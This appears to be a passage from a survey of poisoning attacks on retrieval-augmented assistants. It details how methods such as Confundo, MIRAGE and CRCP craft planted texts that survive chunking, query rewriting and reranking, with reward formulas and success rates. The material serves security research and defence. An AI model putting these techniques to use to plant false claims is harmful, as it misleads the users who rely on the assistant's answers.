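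Attackers who don't trust their guesses enough to rely on sampling alone sometimes investigate part of the target's setup. *InjecMEM* (2026), which presents an attack on assistants that store memories of earlier conversations, also uses invented prompts, but the researchers first extracted the format of the target's real prompt because the attack's effectiveness depended on the exact template. They then averaged over the remaining unknowns using 13 invented prompts, from 372 to 1,958 words long, with the planted text at various depths.

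### Small losses add up over several stages

S(d, φ) combines everything that can go wrong between a planted review and a customer's answer. Another invented example shows how quickly the losses accumulate. Suppose that a false claim survives document splitting in one piece 80% of the time. If it does, the retriever selects it 70% of the time. If the retriever selects it, the reranker keeps it in the final selection 60% of the time, and the answer then repeats the claim 70% of the time. The overall success rate is

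0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.2352

or about 24%, although no single stage stops the claim more than 40% of the time. To reach 88% over four equally difficult stages, the claim would have to survive each of them about 97% of the time.

*Poisoning the Neighborhood* (2026) presents an attack on assistants with large document collections and measures it in two stages. In one setting, the system retrieved planted text for 88.71% of questions, and the attack succeeded for 46.53% of those, giving an overall success rate of 41.28%.

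Multiplying the success rates of the stages is valid only if each rate is measured on texts that passed the earlier stages. A rate measured on texts placed by hand may not meet this condition. An attacker who wants a text to survive the whole pipeline should therefore optimise it for several stages together.

### How Confundo trains a model to write the planted text

Confundo, an attack Hu and colleagues published in 2026, applies this idea to document poisoning. The attacker can't query the target and knows none of its settings. The attacker chooses a target question and the answer to promote, but not how a user will word the question.

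Hu and colleagues don't optimise each planted text separately. They fine-tune a small language model, Qwen3-0.6b, to write such texts, and reward it when a text does well on surrogate components. For a text *p*, a question *q* and a false answer *f′*, the reward has four terms:

reward(p) = r_ret(p, q) + r_gen(p, q, f′) + r_lex(p, q, f′) + r_ppl(p)

The retrieval term, r_ret, measures how similar the text is to the question. One part scores shared words using BM25's word-frequency formula. The other is the mean cosine similarity over three embedding models that make up the surrogate ensemble: Contriever, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and bge-small-en-v1.5. Averaging over them applies the average-case objective to an unknown retriever.

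The generation term, r_gen, comes from a second copy of Qwen3-0.6b, which stays unchanged and stands in for the answering model. This copy receives the question with the planted text as the only passage. The term is 1 if the model's reply contains the false answer and 0 otherwise.

For r_lex, a language model writes a few paraphrases of the question, and the program averages the retrieval and generation terms over these paraphrases. In the shop's case, the text would have to work for both "Can I return this jacket?" and "How long do I have to send something back?". The last term, r_ppl, rewards fluent writing by penalising perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. The text can be at most 40 tokens long.

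To account for document splitting, the program cuts the text at a random point and computes the reward for each piece. It keeps the higher reward because an assistant needs to retrieve only one piece for the attack to succeed. The model therefore learns to write texts in which at least one piece works alone, wherever the cut falls.

Training starts with eight sample texts per question, which the program uses to put the reward terms on a common scale. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model writes several texts for a question, and the program compares their rewards and updates the model to make those with higher rewards more likely.

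### What Confundo achieved

Hu and colleagues ran their main experiments on targets with the bge-small retriever, chunks of 128 tokens and k = 3. They chose these values because they gave the most accurate answers on a validation set. The answering model was either Qwen3-8b or Llama3-8b, and each question had one planted text. They compared Confundo with four earlier attacks (PoisonedRAG, AuthChain, PR-Attack and Joint-GCG) on questions about the Harry Potter novels, news articles (NewsQA) and scanned documents (OCR-Bench).

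The table below gives results for promoting a chosen false answer. Harry Potter was the default dataset and Llama3-8b the default answering model.

| What the target does | Confundo | Earlier attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Receives the exact question | 88% success | Best: AuthChain, 54% |
| Receives a paraphrased question | A drop of 7% | Further drops of 40–50% |
| Uses other chunk sizes | Highest at every size, slightly lower with large chunks | Some improve with large chunks |
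| Uses other retrievers | Planted text almost always retrieved | Retrieved less often |
| Uses other values of k | Highest at every value | Well behind, even at large k |
| Uses other answering models | 86–92% success | Behind by at least 22% |
| Reranks the passages | 78% success | Best: AuthChain, 55% |
| Paraphrases the retrieved passages | 76% success | Lower |
| Paraphrases passages and question | 73% success | Lower |

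The answering models included a DeepSeek model and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from different families than the tiny surrogate. Paraphrasing lowered the success rate less, from 88% to 83%, when the target used Qwen3-8b, which belongs to the surrogate's family.

Hu and colleagues also trained Confundo to make answers more negative and to make models invent content. On PROCON, a set of controversial questions, it raised the share of negative answers from 6% to 60% with Qwen3-8b, while Topic-FlipRAG and FlippedRAG reached at most 10%. On RAGTruth, a dataset for studying invented content in answers, it raised the rate of such content from 6% to 98% with Qwen3-8b and from 2% to 95% with Llama3-8b. It also outperformed OoD and BEAST on RAGTruth, but those two attacks were designed for language models without retrieval.

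A trained Confundo model can also write texts for new questions. On NewsQA, the success rate was 83% for questions from training and 74% for unseen ones. A model trained on Harry Potter instead reached 78% on the same unseen news questions. An attacker might therefore train one model and use it for many topics.

Hu and colleagues then retrained Confundo with one component missing at a time, which gives a better idea of why it works.

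| Version | Text retrieved | Success with Qwen3-8b | Success with Llama3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 88% | 88% |
| Without retrieval optimisation | 66% | 53% | 61% |
| Without generation optimisation | 5% | 9% | 6% |
| Without fluency optimisation | 93% | 77% | 72% |
| Without pipeline optimisation | 91% | 62% | 59% |

The last row is the most relevant to hidden settings. Without training for the processing pipeline, the target still retrieved the text for 91% of questions, but the success rate with Llama3-8b fell by 29 percentage points. So most of the loss must have happened after retrieval, perhaps because the retrieved piece no longer contained enough of the false claim.

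In the third row, the retrieval rate fell to only 5%, although removing the generation term should mainly affect the answers. These texts had the lowest perplexity of all the versions, so training may have drifted towards predictable sentences that had little to do with the question. The success rates of 9% and 6% are higher than the retrieval rate, so the targets must sometimes have given the designated wrong answer without help from the planted text.

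### When the real system differs from the simulated ones

Athalye and colleagues state that their method gives no guarantee outside the chosen distribution. Confundo's reranking result looks like an example. Its reward has no term for a reranker, and adding a reranker to the target lowered its success rate from 88% to 78%. AuthChain's rate hardly changed (54% without the reranker and 55% with it), so Confundo's lead shrank by about a third. Hu and colleagues describe the effect of reranking as limited, which fits Confundo's still-high success rate but leaves out that reranking affected Confundo more than AuthChain.

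*When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CRCP, an attack whose objective includes a reranker. The attack also averages over several ways of splitting a document, shifts the boundaries between chunks at random and uses several versions of the question. Its success rate was 92.19% on questions from Natural Questions with GPT-4o as the answering model. The rate fell to 55.8% without the reranker term and to 61.3% without the boundary term.

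CRCP's optimisation scores every chunk as a separate text, but some systems use late chunking, which runs the whole document through the embedding model before dividing it. At the smallest chunk size, CRCP did about 10 percentage points worse with late chunking. An attacker who simulates many chunk sizes may therefore still fail to account for a different chunking method.

Chunk size could matter for Confundo too. Its main target used 128-token chunks, which are small compared with those in commercial products. *Poisoning the Neighborhood* gives a default limit of 500 tokens for Google Agent Search, a recommended 512 for Microsoft's Azure AI Search, and defaults of 1,024 for Google's RAG Engine and LlamaIndex. A planted text of 40 tokens makes up almost a third of a 128-token chunk but only 5% of an 800-token one. The reported decline with larger chunks was slight, but it would put an attacker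 at a disadvantage against a typical commercial system.

Another group's experiment suggests that Confundo's results may not carry over to every setting. *Cordon-MAS*, the defence paper that adopts Confundo's threat model, tested Confundo-style texts on an undefended assistant with k = 10 and the DeepSeek-Chat model. The success rate averaged 27.5% over five datasets and ranged from 8.2% on Natural Questions to 62% on SciFact, a set of scientific claims. In a separate comparison on Natural Questions, the rate was 4% with DeepSeek-Chat and 38% with GPT-4o, whereas Hu and colleagues found little variation between models.

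The researchers generated their own texts and had a language model judge whether each answer endorsed the false claim, whereas Hu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer was the designated wrong one. The result is therefore not a failed replication. An unfamiliar retriever probably doesn't explain the gap, since the experiment used Contriever, which is in Confundo's ensemble. The number of passages, the questions, the texts and the scoring all differed, so it is hard to say which accounts for the gap.

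### When the surrogates are too much like the target

A test of an attack against unknown settings should use a target whose components the attacker didn't train on. Confundo's headline result of 88% doesn't fully meet this condition, because the default target's retriever, bge-small, is one of the three models in the surrogate ensemble. The result therefore applies to an attacker who happened to include the right retriever among three guesses.

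The tests with other retrievers only partly address this. One of the supposedly unfamiliar retrievers was an implementation of BM25, and Confundo's reward already includes BM25's formula for word frequency. The embedding model e5-base-v2 is a cleaner test, and the planted text did well there too. When Hu and colleagues trained on a single embedding model, the attack worked mainly on targets with that model, while training on all three in the ensemble improved results on the others as well. Unlike the headline figure, this is good evidence for averaging over retrievers.

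Prompt templates are a bigger gap, because the transfer tests vary the chunk size, the retriever, k and the answering model, but not the template or the system prompt. The surrogate answering model receives its input in a simple template of numbered passages followed by the question. Dai and colleagues found that common system prompts greatly reduced the success of earlier attacks, so an ensemble of templates seems at least as useful as an ensemble of retrievers.

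These tests also change one setting at a time and leave the others at their defaults. The shop's assistant might combine larger chunks, an unfamiliar retriever, a reranker and a strict system prompt. The separate results don't show how well Confundo would work against that combination, because a text that barely works after one change may fail after two.

Nie and colleagues make a similar assumption openly. In their main setting, the attacker has surrogate models with the same type of architecture as the victim's models but different weights. This is plausible when most operators use a few popular designs, but it still requires the attacker to know something about the victim's system.

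The best choice of surrogate is still unclear. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants produced 8,648 successful attacks on 13 models. Attacks that worked on the most robust models also worked on others 44–81% of the time, while attacks found on vulnerable models rarely worked on more robust ones. This suggests that attackers do best to practise on the most robust model available. Yet Confundo used a tiny model as its surrogate and worked well against much larger ones. One possible reason is that the two tasks differ. The competition required an AI agent to take a harmful action and conceal it, which well-trained models resist, whereas Confundo only needs a model to accept a plausible statement in a document.

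### What robustness costs

A text that has to work under many configurations may do worse under each one than a text written for that configuration alone. Athalye and colleagues found that attacks on images generally needed more visible changes to withstand a wider range of transformations. If the range includes a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value, no attack can withstand it. An attacker who adds every conceivable configuration to G could similarly end up with a long, conspicuous text, or with no workable text at all.

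The worst-case objective can cause an especially large drop in average success. In another experiment, Wang, Zhang and colleagues looked for a single pattern that would fool a classifier when added to any of ten digit images. For one type of classifier, the worst-case method raised the share of groups in which all ten images succeeded from 2.1% to 4.3%, but the success rate per image fell from 65.79% to 43.54%. An attacker who needed only some of the images to succeed would have done much worse with this method.

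It is unclear how much success Confundo's attacker gives up by not knowing the target's configuration. There is no obvious loss, since Confundo beat the earlier attacks even on exactly worded questions. But those attacks weren't designed for a target that splits documents into 128-token chunks, so they are a poor measure of what an attack built for that target could achieve. A better comparison would be a version of Confundo trained on the target's exact retriever, chunk size, template and answering model, which Hu and colleagues don't report.

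## What changes when the user's question is unknown or rewritten?

An attacker who plants a document must allow for customers wording the same question differently and for the assistant replacing their words with its own search queries. Attack papers often test both with the same paraphrases, but the two affect different parts of the assistant. In the formula for the pipeline, the retriever receives the rewritten question, W(q), while the prompt template receives the customer's words, q. A customer's wording can therefore change both the retrieved passages and the answer, whereas rewriting normally changes only the passages.

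### Four forms of query rewriting

Suppose a customer tells the shop's assistant that a rain jacket bought in the sale arrived three weeks ago, then asks, "Can I still send it back, and would I get a refund or a voucher?" The table gives invented examples of what each form of rewriting might produce, with an ordinary paraphrase for comparison.

| Form | What the retriever might receive |
|---|---|
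| Paraphrase | "Is it still possible to return it, and would that be for money or a voucher?" |
| Reformulation with chat history | "return sale rain jacket three weeks after delivery, refund or voucher" |
| Splitting | "rain jacket return period" and "sale items refund or voucher" |
| Expansion | "return rain jacket refund voucher exchange wrong size returns policy" |
| Hypothetical answer | "Customers can return sale jackets within 30 days and receive a voucher." |

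Reformulation fills in what the customer left out, because a search engine can't tell what "it" means. Splitting turns a question with several parts into several searches. *QREF* (2026), which presents a research system for search agents, combines the two by instructing a model to write queries that make sense on their own and to break a broad question into separate parts. The agent in *KnowGPO* (2026) can send up to five short keyword queries at once and is instructed to split questions about several entities.

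Expansion adds related words that a relevant document might contain. In HyDE (hypothetical document embeddings), a model writes a hypothetical answer and the retriever looks for documents that resemble it. That answer may be wrong, and the instructions in *QREF* forbid putting suspected answers into queries. *Out of Style* (2025), a study of how varied wording affects RAG systems, found that HyDE improved one retriever's results by 2.61% on average for questions with typos or unusual levels of formality, politeness or readability. But it made results 5.43% worse for the original questions and 11% worse for questions translated into another language and back. So rewriting can considerably change what is retrieved even without an attack.

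Vendors describe their query rewriters only in general terms. OpenAI says that ChatGPT search typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries when it uses outside search providers, and its page for business and education customers gives a similar description. An attacker could learn from this that questions are reformulated and possibly split, but couldn't predict the actual queries.

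### What commercial assistants search for

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The median number of searches per prompt ranged from two for Claude to four for Grok. Claude sent its queries one at a time, while the other three assistants sent several at once.

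Nearly 80% of the prompts had more than 20 terms, but almost all the queries had fewer than 10 to 15. Some of the new words in the queries came from earlier in the conversation or from the results of previous searches, so an attacker couldn't have predicted them from the question alone.

*Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* (2026) counted fewer searches. It examined 90 ChatGPT responses that showed their search queries, and 85 of them listed only one. Of 179 Gemini responses with web search available, 108 showed no query, 10 showed one, 54 showed two and 7 showed three. The ChatGPT responses came from 30 questions, each run three times, so they may not represent the long and varied prompts that people donated.

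An assistant may also decide not to search, in which case a planted web page can't affect the answer. When Amani and colleagues sent the same 1,000 prompts to several models, GPT-5.3-chat ran a search for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. The operator's instructions also affected how often a model searched: o4-mini did so for 634 prompts with its own instructions but for 478 with those of GPT-5.3-chat. An attack that worked in 60% of the cases where the assistant searched would work in about 8% of all cases at the lowest of these search rates and about 50% at the highest.

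Whether an assistant searches also depends on the topic. In *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026), ChatGPT searched for 18 of 23 commercial prompts from real users but for only 2 of the other 57. Someone who plants false claims about products would therefore get more chances to have them retrieved than these overall search rates suggest.

### How MIRAGE makes up for the missing questions

MIRAGE, the attack by Chen and colleagues, is designed to cover the questions people might ask, even though the attacker hasn't seen any of them. The attacker alters a public document, such as the shop's returns policy, in three stages.

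In the first stage, a language model (gpt-oss-120b) lists the document's main factual claims and writes questions about them. To vary the questions, it writes as six personas based on a 1987 model of how people look for information: a novice, a learner, an explorer, a critic, an expert and an analyst. The novice might ask what a return period is, while the analyst might ask for the exact number of days. Each persona writes three questions per claim, so an attack on a single fact has 18 questions. The model also drafts a false version of the document that keeps the original's style and structure.

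The second stage adds some of these questions to the draft to move its vector closer to those of likely searches. For a single fact, the model works one question from each persona into the normal prose. The questions came from the true document and could bring the true claim back into the text, so the model must keep the false version fixed and fit the questions around it. Too many questions would make the text less coherent and could weaken its match with any particular search.

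The third stage revises the document using surrogate models. Each version *d* receives the score

S(d) = ½ · S_ret(d) + ½ · S_mis(d)

where both terms run from 0 to 100. The retrieval term, S_ret, is based on the average cosine similarity between the document and a sample of six synthetic questions, one per persona, with bge-m3 as the surrogate retriever. For the misleading term, S_mis, a surrogate model answers a question after receiving both the true document and the false one, and a judge model decides whether the answer supports the false claim. The test runs with the two documents in both orders because their position could affect the answer.

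To improve the document, a language model compares the best and worst versions so far, explains why the best one scored higher, and uses that explanation to make edits. It writes six new versions per round for up to 20 rounds, and stops early after three rounds without improvement.

### How well MIRAGE worked on questions it had not seen

Chen and colleagues tested the attack on three collections with longer documents than most earlier studies used: BioASQ (biomedical literature), FinQA (financial reports) and TiEBe (news events). They ran 1,000 trials on each. In every trial they added one false document, asked the dataset's original question, and then removed the document. They had not used that question to build the attack.

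The target used Qwen3-Embedding-8B as its retriever and GPT-4o mini as its answering model, with k = 5. Neither model had served as a surrogate, so the main result is a cleaner test of transfer than Confundo's.

Chen and colleagues must have calculated their published success rates only from trials in which the system retrieved the false document, because they leave the rate undefined when an attack's documents never reach the top five, and some of their success rates are higher than the matching retrieval rates. The overall attack success rate (ASR) in the table is therefore the published success rate multiplied by the retrieval rate, including for the best of six earlier attacks.

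| Dataset and target | Retrieved | Success if retrieved | Overall ASR | Best earlier attack, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ, one fact | 75.7% | 78.3% | 59.3% | 39.2% |
| FinQA, one fact | 99.7% | 95.8% | 95.5% | 83.3% |
| TiEBe, one fact | 100% | 74.8% | 74.8% | 54.3% |
| BioASQ, whole document | 40.2% | 46.8% | 18.8% | 8.6% |
| FinQA, whole document | 40.5% | 42.7% | 17.3% | 16.8% |
| TiEBe, whole document | 89.7% | 17.5% | 15.7% | 11.8% |

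MIRAGE did best in every row, but its success depended heavily on how broad the target was. An attacker who wants to mislead customers about the return period can concentrate on questions about that one fact, while an attacker who wants to falsify every rule in the returns policy has to prepare a single document for many different questions. With broad targets of this kind, the overall ASR was below 20% on all three datasets.

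The earlier attacks were given MIRAGE's synthetic questions instead of the exact ones they were designed for, and several still did well at retrieval. The black-box version of PoisonedRAG reached the top five results for 69.6% of the BioASQ questions, about six percentage points behind MIRAGE. Most of MIRAGE's advantage on BioASQ came from influencing the answering model's output after retrieval. A set of plausible questions seems to largely replace knowledge of the real one, even for a fairly crude attack.

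Chen and colleagues also added MIRAGE's components one at a time on BioASQ. The personas raised the retrieval rate from 74.2% to 80.3% and the overall ASR from about 45% to 49%. Adding the misleading term then lowered the retrieval rate to 75.7% but raised the overall ASR to 59%. The personas therefore help, but account for a fairly small part of the overall ASR.

The results of the single-fact tests apply to an attacker who has correctly guessed what someone will ask about, so they don't show that an attacker can succeed without knowing anything about users' questions. The exact wording of the question was hidden, but the attacker started with the right document and the correct answer. The model that wrote the synthetic questions was given that answer and told to work backwards from it. For BioASQ, where a question could have several relevant documents, the researchers kept only the one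 most similar to the question, and the attack started from that document.

Starting from a paraphrase of the source document reduced the overall attack success rate to about 52%, so the attack can work without the exact text. But the shop's customers may ask questions that none of the personas cover, or ask about the return period in the middle of a complaint about a zip.

### Hiding a document from questions nobody has asked yet

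An attacker can also make a true document harder to find. *Someone Hid It!* (Li, Cao and colleagues, ICML 2026) studies an attacker who can make a small edit to an existing document, as a Wikipedia contributor can. The attacker doesn't know the questions, the retriever or the rest of the collection.

The attacker adds a few tokens that move the document's vector away from those of other texts on its topic, so that questions on the topic become less likely to retrieve it. Let *g* be a surrogate retriever and 𝒳 the set of texts on the topic. The attacker looks for an edited document *d′* that solves

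min_{d′} max_{X∈𝒳} sim( g(d′), g(X) )

The program optimises the added tokens for the worst case, which is the question most similar to the document. A language model first writes sample questions. The program then alternates between changing the tokens to make the document less similar to the closest question and changing the questions to make them more similar to the document.

Li and colleagues added ten tokens per document and tested seven retrievers on questions about economics, psychology, biology and robotics. The effect was small for six of the retrievers, where the share of relevant documents in the top 50 fell by between 0.4 and 4.2 percentage points. For the seventh, Qwen1.5-7B, it fell from 44.2% to 37.5%. The attacker's surrogate was a smaller Qwen1.5 model, so the largest effect was on a model closely related to the one used to develop the attack.

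The reverse attack was much weaker. Li and colleagues picked a random economics document and tried to make unrelated questions retrieve it. The share that did rose from 0.2% to 0.6%. They also doubt the method would work well for moving a document up the ranking on its own topic, because it is designed to move documents in or out of a topic. In the shop example, an attacker who has no idea what users will ask might make a shared help page slightly harder to find, but would struggle to promote a false review this way.

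### Does surviving a paraphrase mean surviving a rewriter?

Researchers usually test rewriting by having a language model paraphrase the question. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), for example, tests paraphrasing among other defences. MIRAGE's test used GPT-4o mini, instructed to write one paraphrase. On BioASQ, the retrieval rate fell from 75.7% to 74.3% and the overall attack success rate from about 59% to 56%.

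The earlier attacks lost little at the retrieval stage either, with PoisonedRAG's rate falling from 69.6% to 68.9%. None of the attacks in this comparison used the exact question, so the paraphrase only replaced one unseen wording with another. Hu and colleagues found, when they compared Confundo with earlier methods, that paraphrasing weakens attacks more when they are tuned to a particular wording.

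*InceptionRAG* tests a different kind of attack, which splits a false claim between two documents. One gives the false answer for something similar, and the other states that the two things share the relevant property. For the shop, one document might give another retailer's return period as 90 days, and the other might state that the shop has the same rules as that retailer. Neither document states the false claim about the shop, but a model that reads both can infer it.

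The researchers built the documents from the original questions and then searched with five rewritten versions of each question. A language model wrote these versions, with instructions to preserve the exact meaning, keep the question form and not add or remove constraints. With the Contriever retriever, the search found both documents in 100% of cases on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and in 99.8% on MS MARCO, a set of web search questions.

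These are retrieval rates only. They are a reasonable measure when a rewriter inside the assistant changes the search but the answering model still receives the original question. They are less adequate when the customer words the question differently, because the answering model then receives the new wording too. The MS MARCO rate is higher than the 95% that the same paper reports for Contriever in its comparison of retrievers. Rewriting is unlikely to have made the attack's documents easier to find, so the two tests probably differed in some other way.

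The attack worked on many paraphrases in these tests, but it may not work on commercial products, because their rewriters may do more than paraphrase. In an example from *From Prompt to Recommendation*, a user asked ChatGPT to suggest one accounting program, and the search query added "small business", "key features" and "why choose one", none of which the user had mentioned. InceptionRAG's rewriter had instructions not to make this kind of change.

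HyDE is even further from a paraphrase, because it matches documents against a hypothetical answer instead of the question. Starting a planted text with a copy of the expected question therefore helps the attacker less. If the hypothetical answer happens to contain the correct return period, the search may also rank the shop's real policy above the false claim. But a false document written like an ordinary returns policy might match the hypothetical answer very well.

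Rewriting could even make an attack easier. The assistant might turn "Can I still send it back?", "it doesn't fit, what now" and "refund jacket too small" into the same search, "rain jacket return policy". The attacker would then have to prepare for one search instead of three questions. This seems most likely for simple questions at the start of a conversation, since later searches can include details from the chat history.

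An attacker who can use the assistant can also learn from its responses. In *RIPRAG*, Lv, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to write false documents. They repeatedly inserted the documents into the target system, asked it questions and used the success or failure of each attack as feedback. The attack used no information about the system's components. Any rewriter in the system would affect this feedback, so the training could adapt to it without the attacker seeing a rewritten query. However, this would take many insertions and questions, and the rewriter might treat a real customer's conversation differently from the attacker's questions.

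### When one question becomes several searches

Splitting a question gives a planted document more chances. Suppose again that a planted review has a 10% chance of being retrieved, this time in any one search. If the assistant runs three searches with independent outcomes, the chance that at least one of them finds the review is

1 − (1 − 0.1)³ = 27.1%

The outcomes wouldn't be independent, because searches derived from the same question tend to return similar documents. If all three returned the same results, the chance would still be 10%. Splitting the question can also lower the chance, for example if the review matched the full question well but neither of its parts.

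More searches also bring in more legitimate text. With three independent searches, the overall ASR exceeds the earlier example's 8% only if the review still steers the answer in more than about 30% of the cases where the assistant retrieves it. A separate search for "returns policy" might find the real 30-day rule and push that share below the threshold.

Attacks like InceptionRAG need the model to process two documents together, so their success can depend on how the assistant combines search results. The attack can still work if separate searches find the two documents, as long as both end up in the same prompt. If the assistant answers each part of the question separately, the model may never connect the documents. The defence proposed in *InceptionRAG* exploits this by having the model answer from each document on its own and taking a majority vote. It reduced the attack's success, but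 also made answers less accurate on questions that require information from several documents.

Amani and colleagues found that when assistants search in several rounds, they take some new search terms from earlier results. A planted page that appears in the first round could therefore influence what the assistant searches for in the second, and perhaps lead it to another page by the same attacker.

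Researchers have measured how many searches assistants run, but MIRAGE and InceptionRAG test rewriting by searching with one wording at a time and don't combine the results of several searches, so their tests can't show which of these effects is stronger. InceptionRAG's five rewritten questions are all versions of the same question, so they don't test what happens when an assistant splits a question and searches for different parts of it.

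## How much do document splitting, retrieval and reranking settings matter?

After any query rewriting, a planted document has to get through the splitter, the retriever and the reranker before the answering model reads it. Estimates of the effect of these settings on attacks range from almost nothing to a fall from 86% to 3%. Much of this gap seems to be due to differences between the attacks. Those that rely on a trick to get retrieved can lose nearly all their effect when the pipeline changes, whereas plain false documents and attacks designed for the full pipeline lose much less.

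### Small effects in an early study

In 2024, De Stefano and colleagues tested ten parameters of a question-answering assistant built with LangChain, changing one at a time from a default configuration. The default used 1,000-character chunks with a 200-character overlap, a small embedding model (MiniLM-L6-v2), k = 6, no reranker and Llama3-8B as the answering model.

The collection held 3,000 unrelated pages and, for each of 119 questions, a Wikipedia page with the correct answer. GPT-4 wrote a false answer and a false document for each question. It also reworded the questions, because most of the models did better on the original wording, which they had probably seen in training. The attacker knew a likely question but not its exact wording or any of the settings.

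Without an attack, the assistant answered 74.8% of the questions correctly. When the researchers planted plain false documents, it gave only the correct answer to 42.9% of the questions, only the false answer to 19.3%, both to 18.5% and neither to the rest.

De Stefano and colleagues also tested four published methods of making a document rank higher. Query+ copies the expected question into the document, IDEM has a language model write sentences that link the document to the question, and ASC and PAT optimise a short string of tokens. The position of this added text matters because a splitter can separate it from the false claim. When the text was directly before the claim, the assistant gave only the false answer in 27.4% of cases on average. When it was at the start of the document, the share was 18.3%, slightly lower than for plain documents. The paper says that placing the text directly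 before the claim typically doubles the share, but only PAT's rate doubled, and the average rose by half. An attacker can place the text there without knowing the chunk size.

Most changes to a single setting had little effect. Larger chunks and overlaps helped the assistant slightly. Retrieving fewer passages (a lower k) helped the attacker, because it left less room for a correct passage beside the false one. One BGE reranker made the attacks less successful but also halved the assistant's accuracy. The better attacks succeeded around 40% of the time under most settings, while ASC did no better than plain documents.

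Finally, the researchers combined the settings that had looked best: 1,200-character chunks with a 600-character overlap, a larger OpenAI embedding model, k = 12 and GPT-4. The table compares this combination with the default. The last two columns also count answers that contained both the false claim and the correct one.

| Attack | False answer only, default | False answer only, combined settings | Any false answer, default | Any false answer, combined settings |
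|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain false document | 19.3% | 21.0% | 37.8% | 25.2% |
| ASC, aggressive version | 18.5% | 16.8% | 33.6% | 16.8% |
| ASC, natural version | 18.5% | 18.5% | 31.9% | 21.0% |
| PAT | 24.4% | 22.7% | 42.0% | 23.5% |
| IDEM | 37.0% | 30.3% | 53.0% | 37.0% |
| Query+ | 38.7% | 31.9% | 58.0% | 36.1% |

De Stefano and colleagues conclude that the parameters are largely ineffective as a defence. That is a fair reading of the first two columns of figures. But the combined settings lowered the share of answers containing the false claim by 11 to 22 percentage points, which would matter to a shop that doesn't want its assistant to mention a 90-day return period at all. It's unclear which setting caused the drop, because the answering model changed along with the other settings.

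### Splitting and reranking together

In 2026, Nie and colleagues found much larger effects. They ran three earlier attacks on questions from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, using six answering models. The attacks were the black-box version of PoisonedRAG, which needs only the target question; PARADOX; and Joint-GCG, which uses gradients to optimise a text for both the retriever and the answering model.

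In a pipeline with only a retriever and an answering model, these attacks succeeded 84% to 96% of the time. When the researchers added document splitting and a reranker, the attacks succeeded 12% to 37% of the time. With GPT-4o on Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 88% to 13% and Joint-GCG's from 94% to 32%. The assistant's accuracy without an attack hardly changed, going from 46% to 45%.

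Splitting can cause such a loss. Suppose a 300-character review begins with a copy of the expected question and ends with the false claim about a 90-day return period. A splitter with a limit of 128 characters would cut it into three pieces. The claim would be in the last piece, which would look much less like the question than the first piece does.

Nie and colleagues measure this effect with a signal retention rate. For a question *q* and a planted document *d* that the splitter cuts into chunks *c*, it is

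SRR = max_c sim(q, c) / sim(q, d)

The researchers divided the best chunk's similarity to the question by the whole document's similarity to the question. At 128 characters per chunk, the median ratio was about 0.3 for all three earlier attacks. They found that a chunk needed a ratio of about 0.7 to survive reranking reliably.

The figure for PoisonedRAG is puzzling. Its planted texts contain the question, and a typical question from Natural Questions is about nine words long, so the question should fit in one 128-character chunk. That chunk should be at least as similar to the question as the whole document is. The measure also doesn't take into account whether the best chunk contains the false claim. The fall in attack success is therefore better supported than this explanation of it.

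CRCP, the researchers' own attack, succeeded 89% to 96% of the time in the full pipeline, although the attacker doesn't know the exact chunk settings. Chunk size still made some difference to how often it succeeded. With GPT-4o on Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 80% to 85% of the time with chunks of 128 characters and 89% to 94% with chunks of 512, depending on the retriever and reranker.

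Removing the term for coherence within a chunk from CRCP's objective lowered the success rate to 43%, while removing the reranker term lowered it to 56%. These results don't support Nie and colleagues' claim that the reranker term is the most important part of the objective. They also give the loss from removing the coherence term as 19 percentage points, but it is 49 points when calculated from the published rates.

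### What a reranker removes

*Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, also from 2026, tests the reranker without changing the splitting. The researchers planted five texts for each target question. The retriever selected 100 candidates, and a reranker chose five of them for the answering model.

The table gives results for Natural Questions with Llama3-8B and a MiniLM reranker. With five planted texts and five places, the paper's retrieval score equals the share of places the attacker filled. The last two rows show the researchers' own attacks.

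| Attack | Success without reranker | Success with reranker | Places filled without reranker | Places filled with reranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 67.2% | 2.4% | 76% | 0.1% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 85.8% | 3.0% | 93% | 1% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 85.0% | 27.2% | 89% | 17% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 72.6% | 34.8% | 91% | 24% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 44.2% | 15.8% | 96% | 10% |
| Plain disinformation | 37.0% | 27.6% | 29% | 18% |
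| P2A | 91.8% | 63.0% | 97% | 56% |
| P3A | 82.2% | 72.2% | 96% | 84% |

CorruptRAG-AS, which presents the correct answer as outdated, lost almost all its places and its success. Plain disinformation, which isn't tailored for retrieval, lost much less. A retriever computes separate vectors for the question and the passage and then compares them, so copying the question into a text can raise its score whatever comes after the copy. A reranker processes the question and the passage together and can give a low score to a passage whose parts don't fit together.

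The researchers fine-tuned their reranker on 1,000 further questions with legitimate documents, which raised the assistant's accuracy without an attack from 33.4% to 37.4%. They also appended the target question to every candidate before reranking, so planted texts gained no advantage from containing a copy of it. They don't report the effect of each step separately. A shop that switches on a standard reranker without these steps may get less protection. De Stefano and colleagues found that standard rerankers, including one from the MiniLM family, made little difference.

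### What knowing the reranker is worth

P2A and P3A allow a fairly direct comparison between an attacker who knows the reranker and one who doesn't. Both attackers know the target question. In P2A, the attacker cannot access any model in the target system and uses a language model to write a short, confident passage that states the false answer. In P3A, the attacker also has the reranker's weights and uses them to find small character edits that raise the passage's score. On Natural Questions, these edits changed about 1% of the text.

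Knowing the reranker raised the attacker's success rate on Natural Questions by 9 percentage points with Llama3-8B, 16 with Qwen2.5-7B and 19 with Gemma-9B. It did not raise the success rate on HotpotQA with Llama3-8B, since P2A already succeeded 73% of the time.

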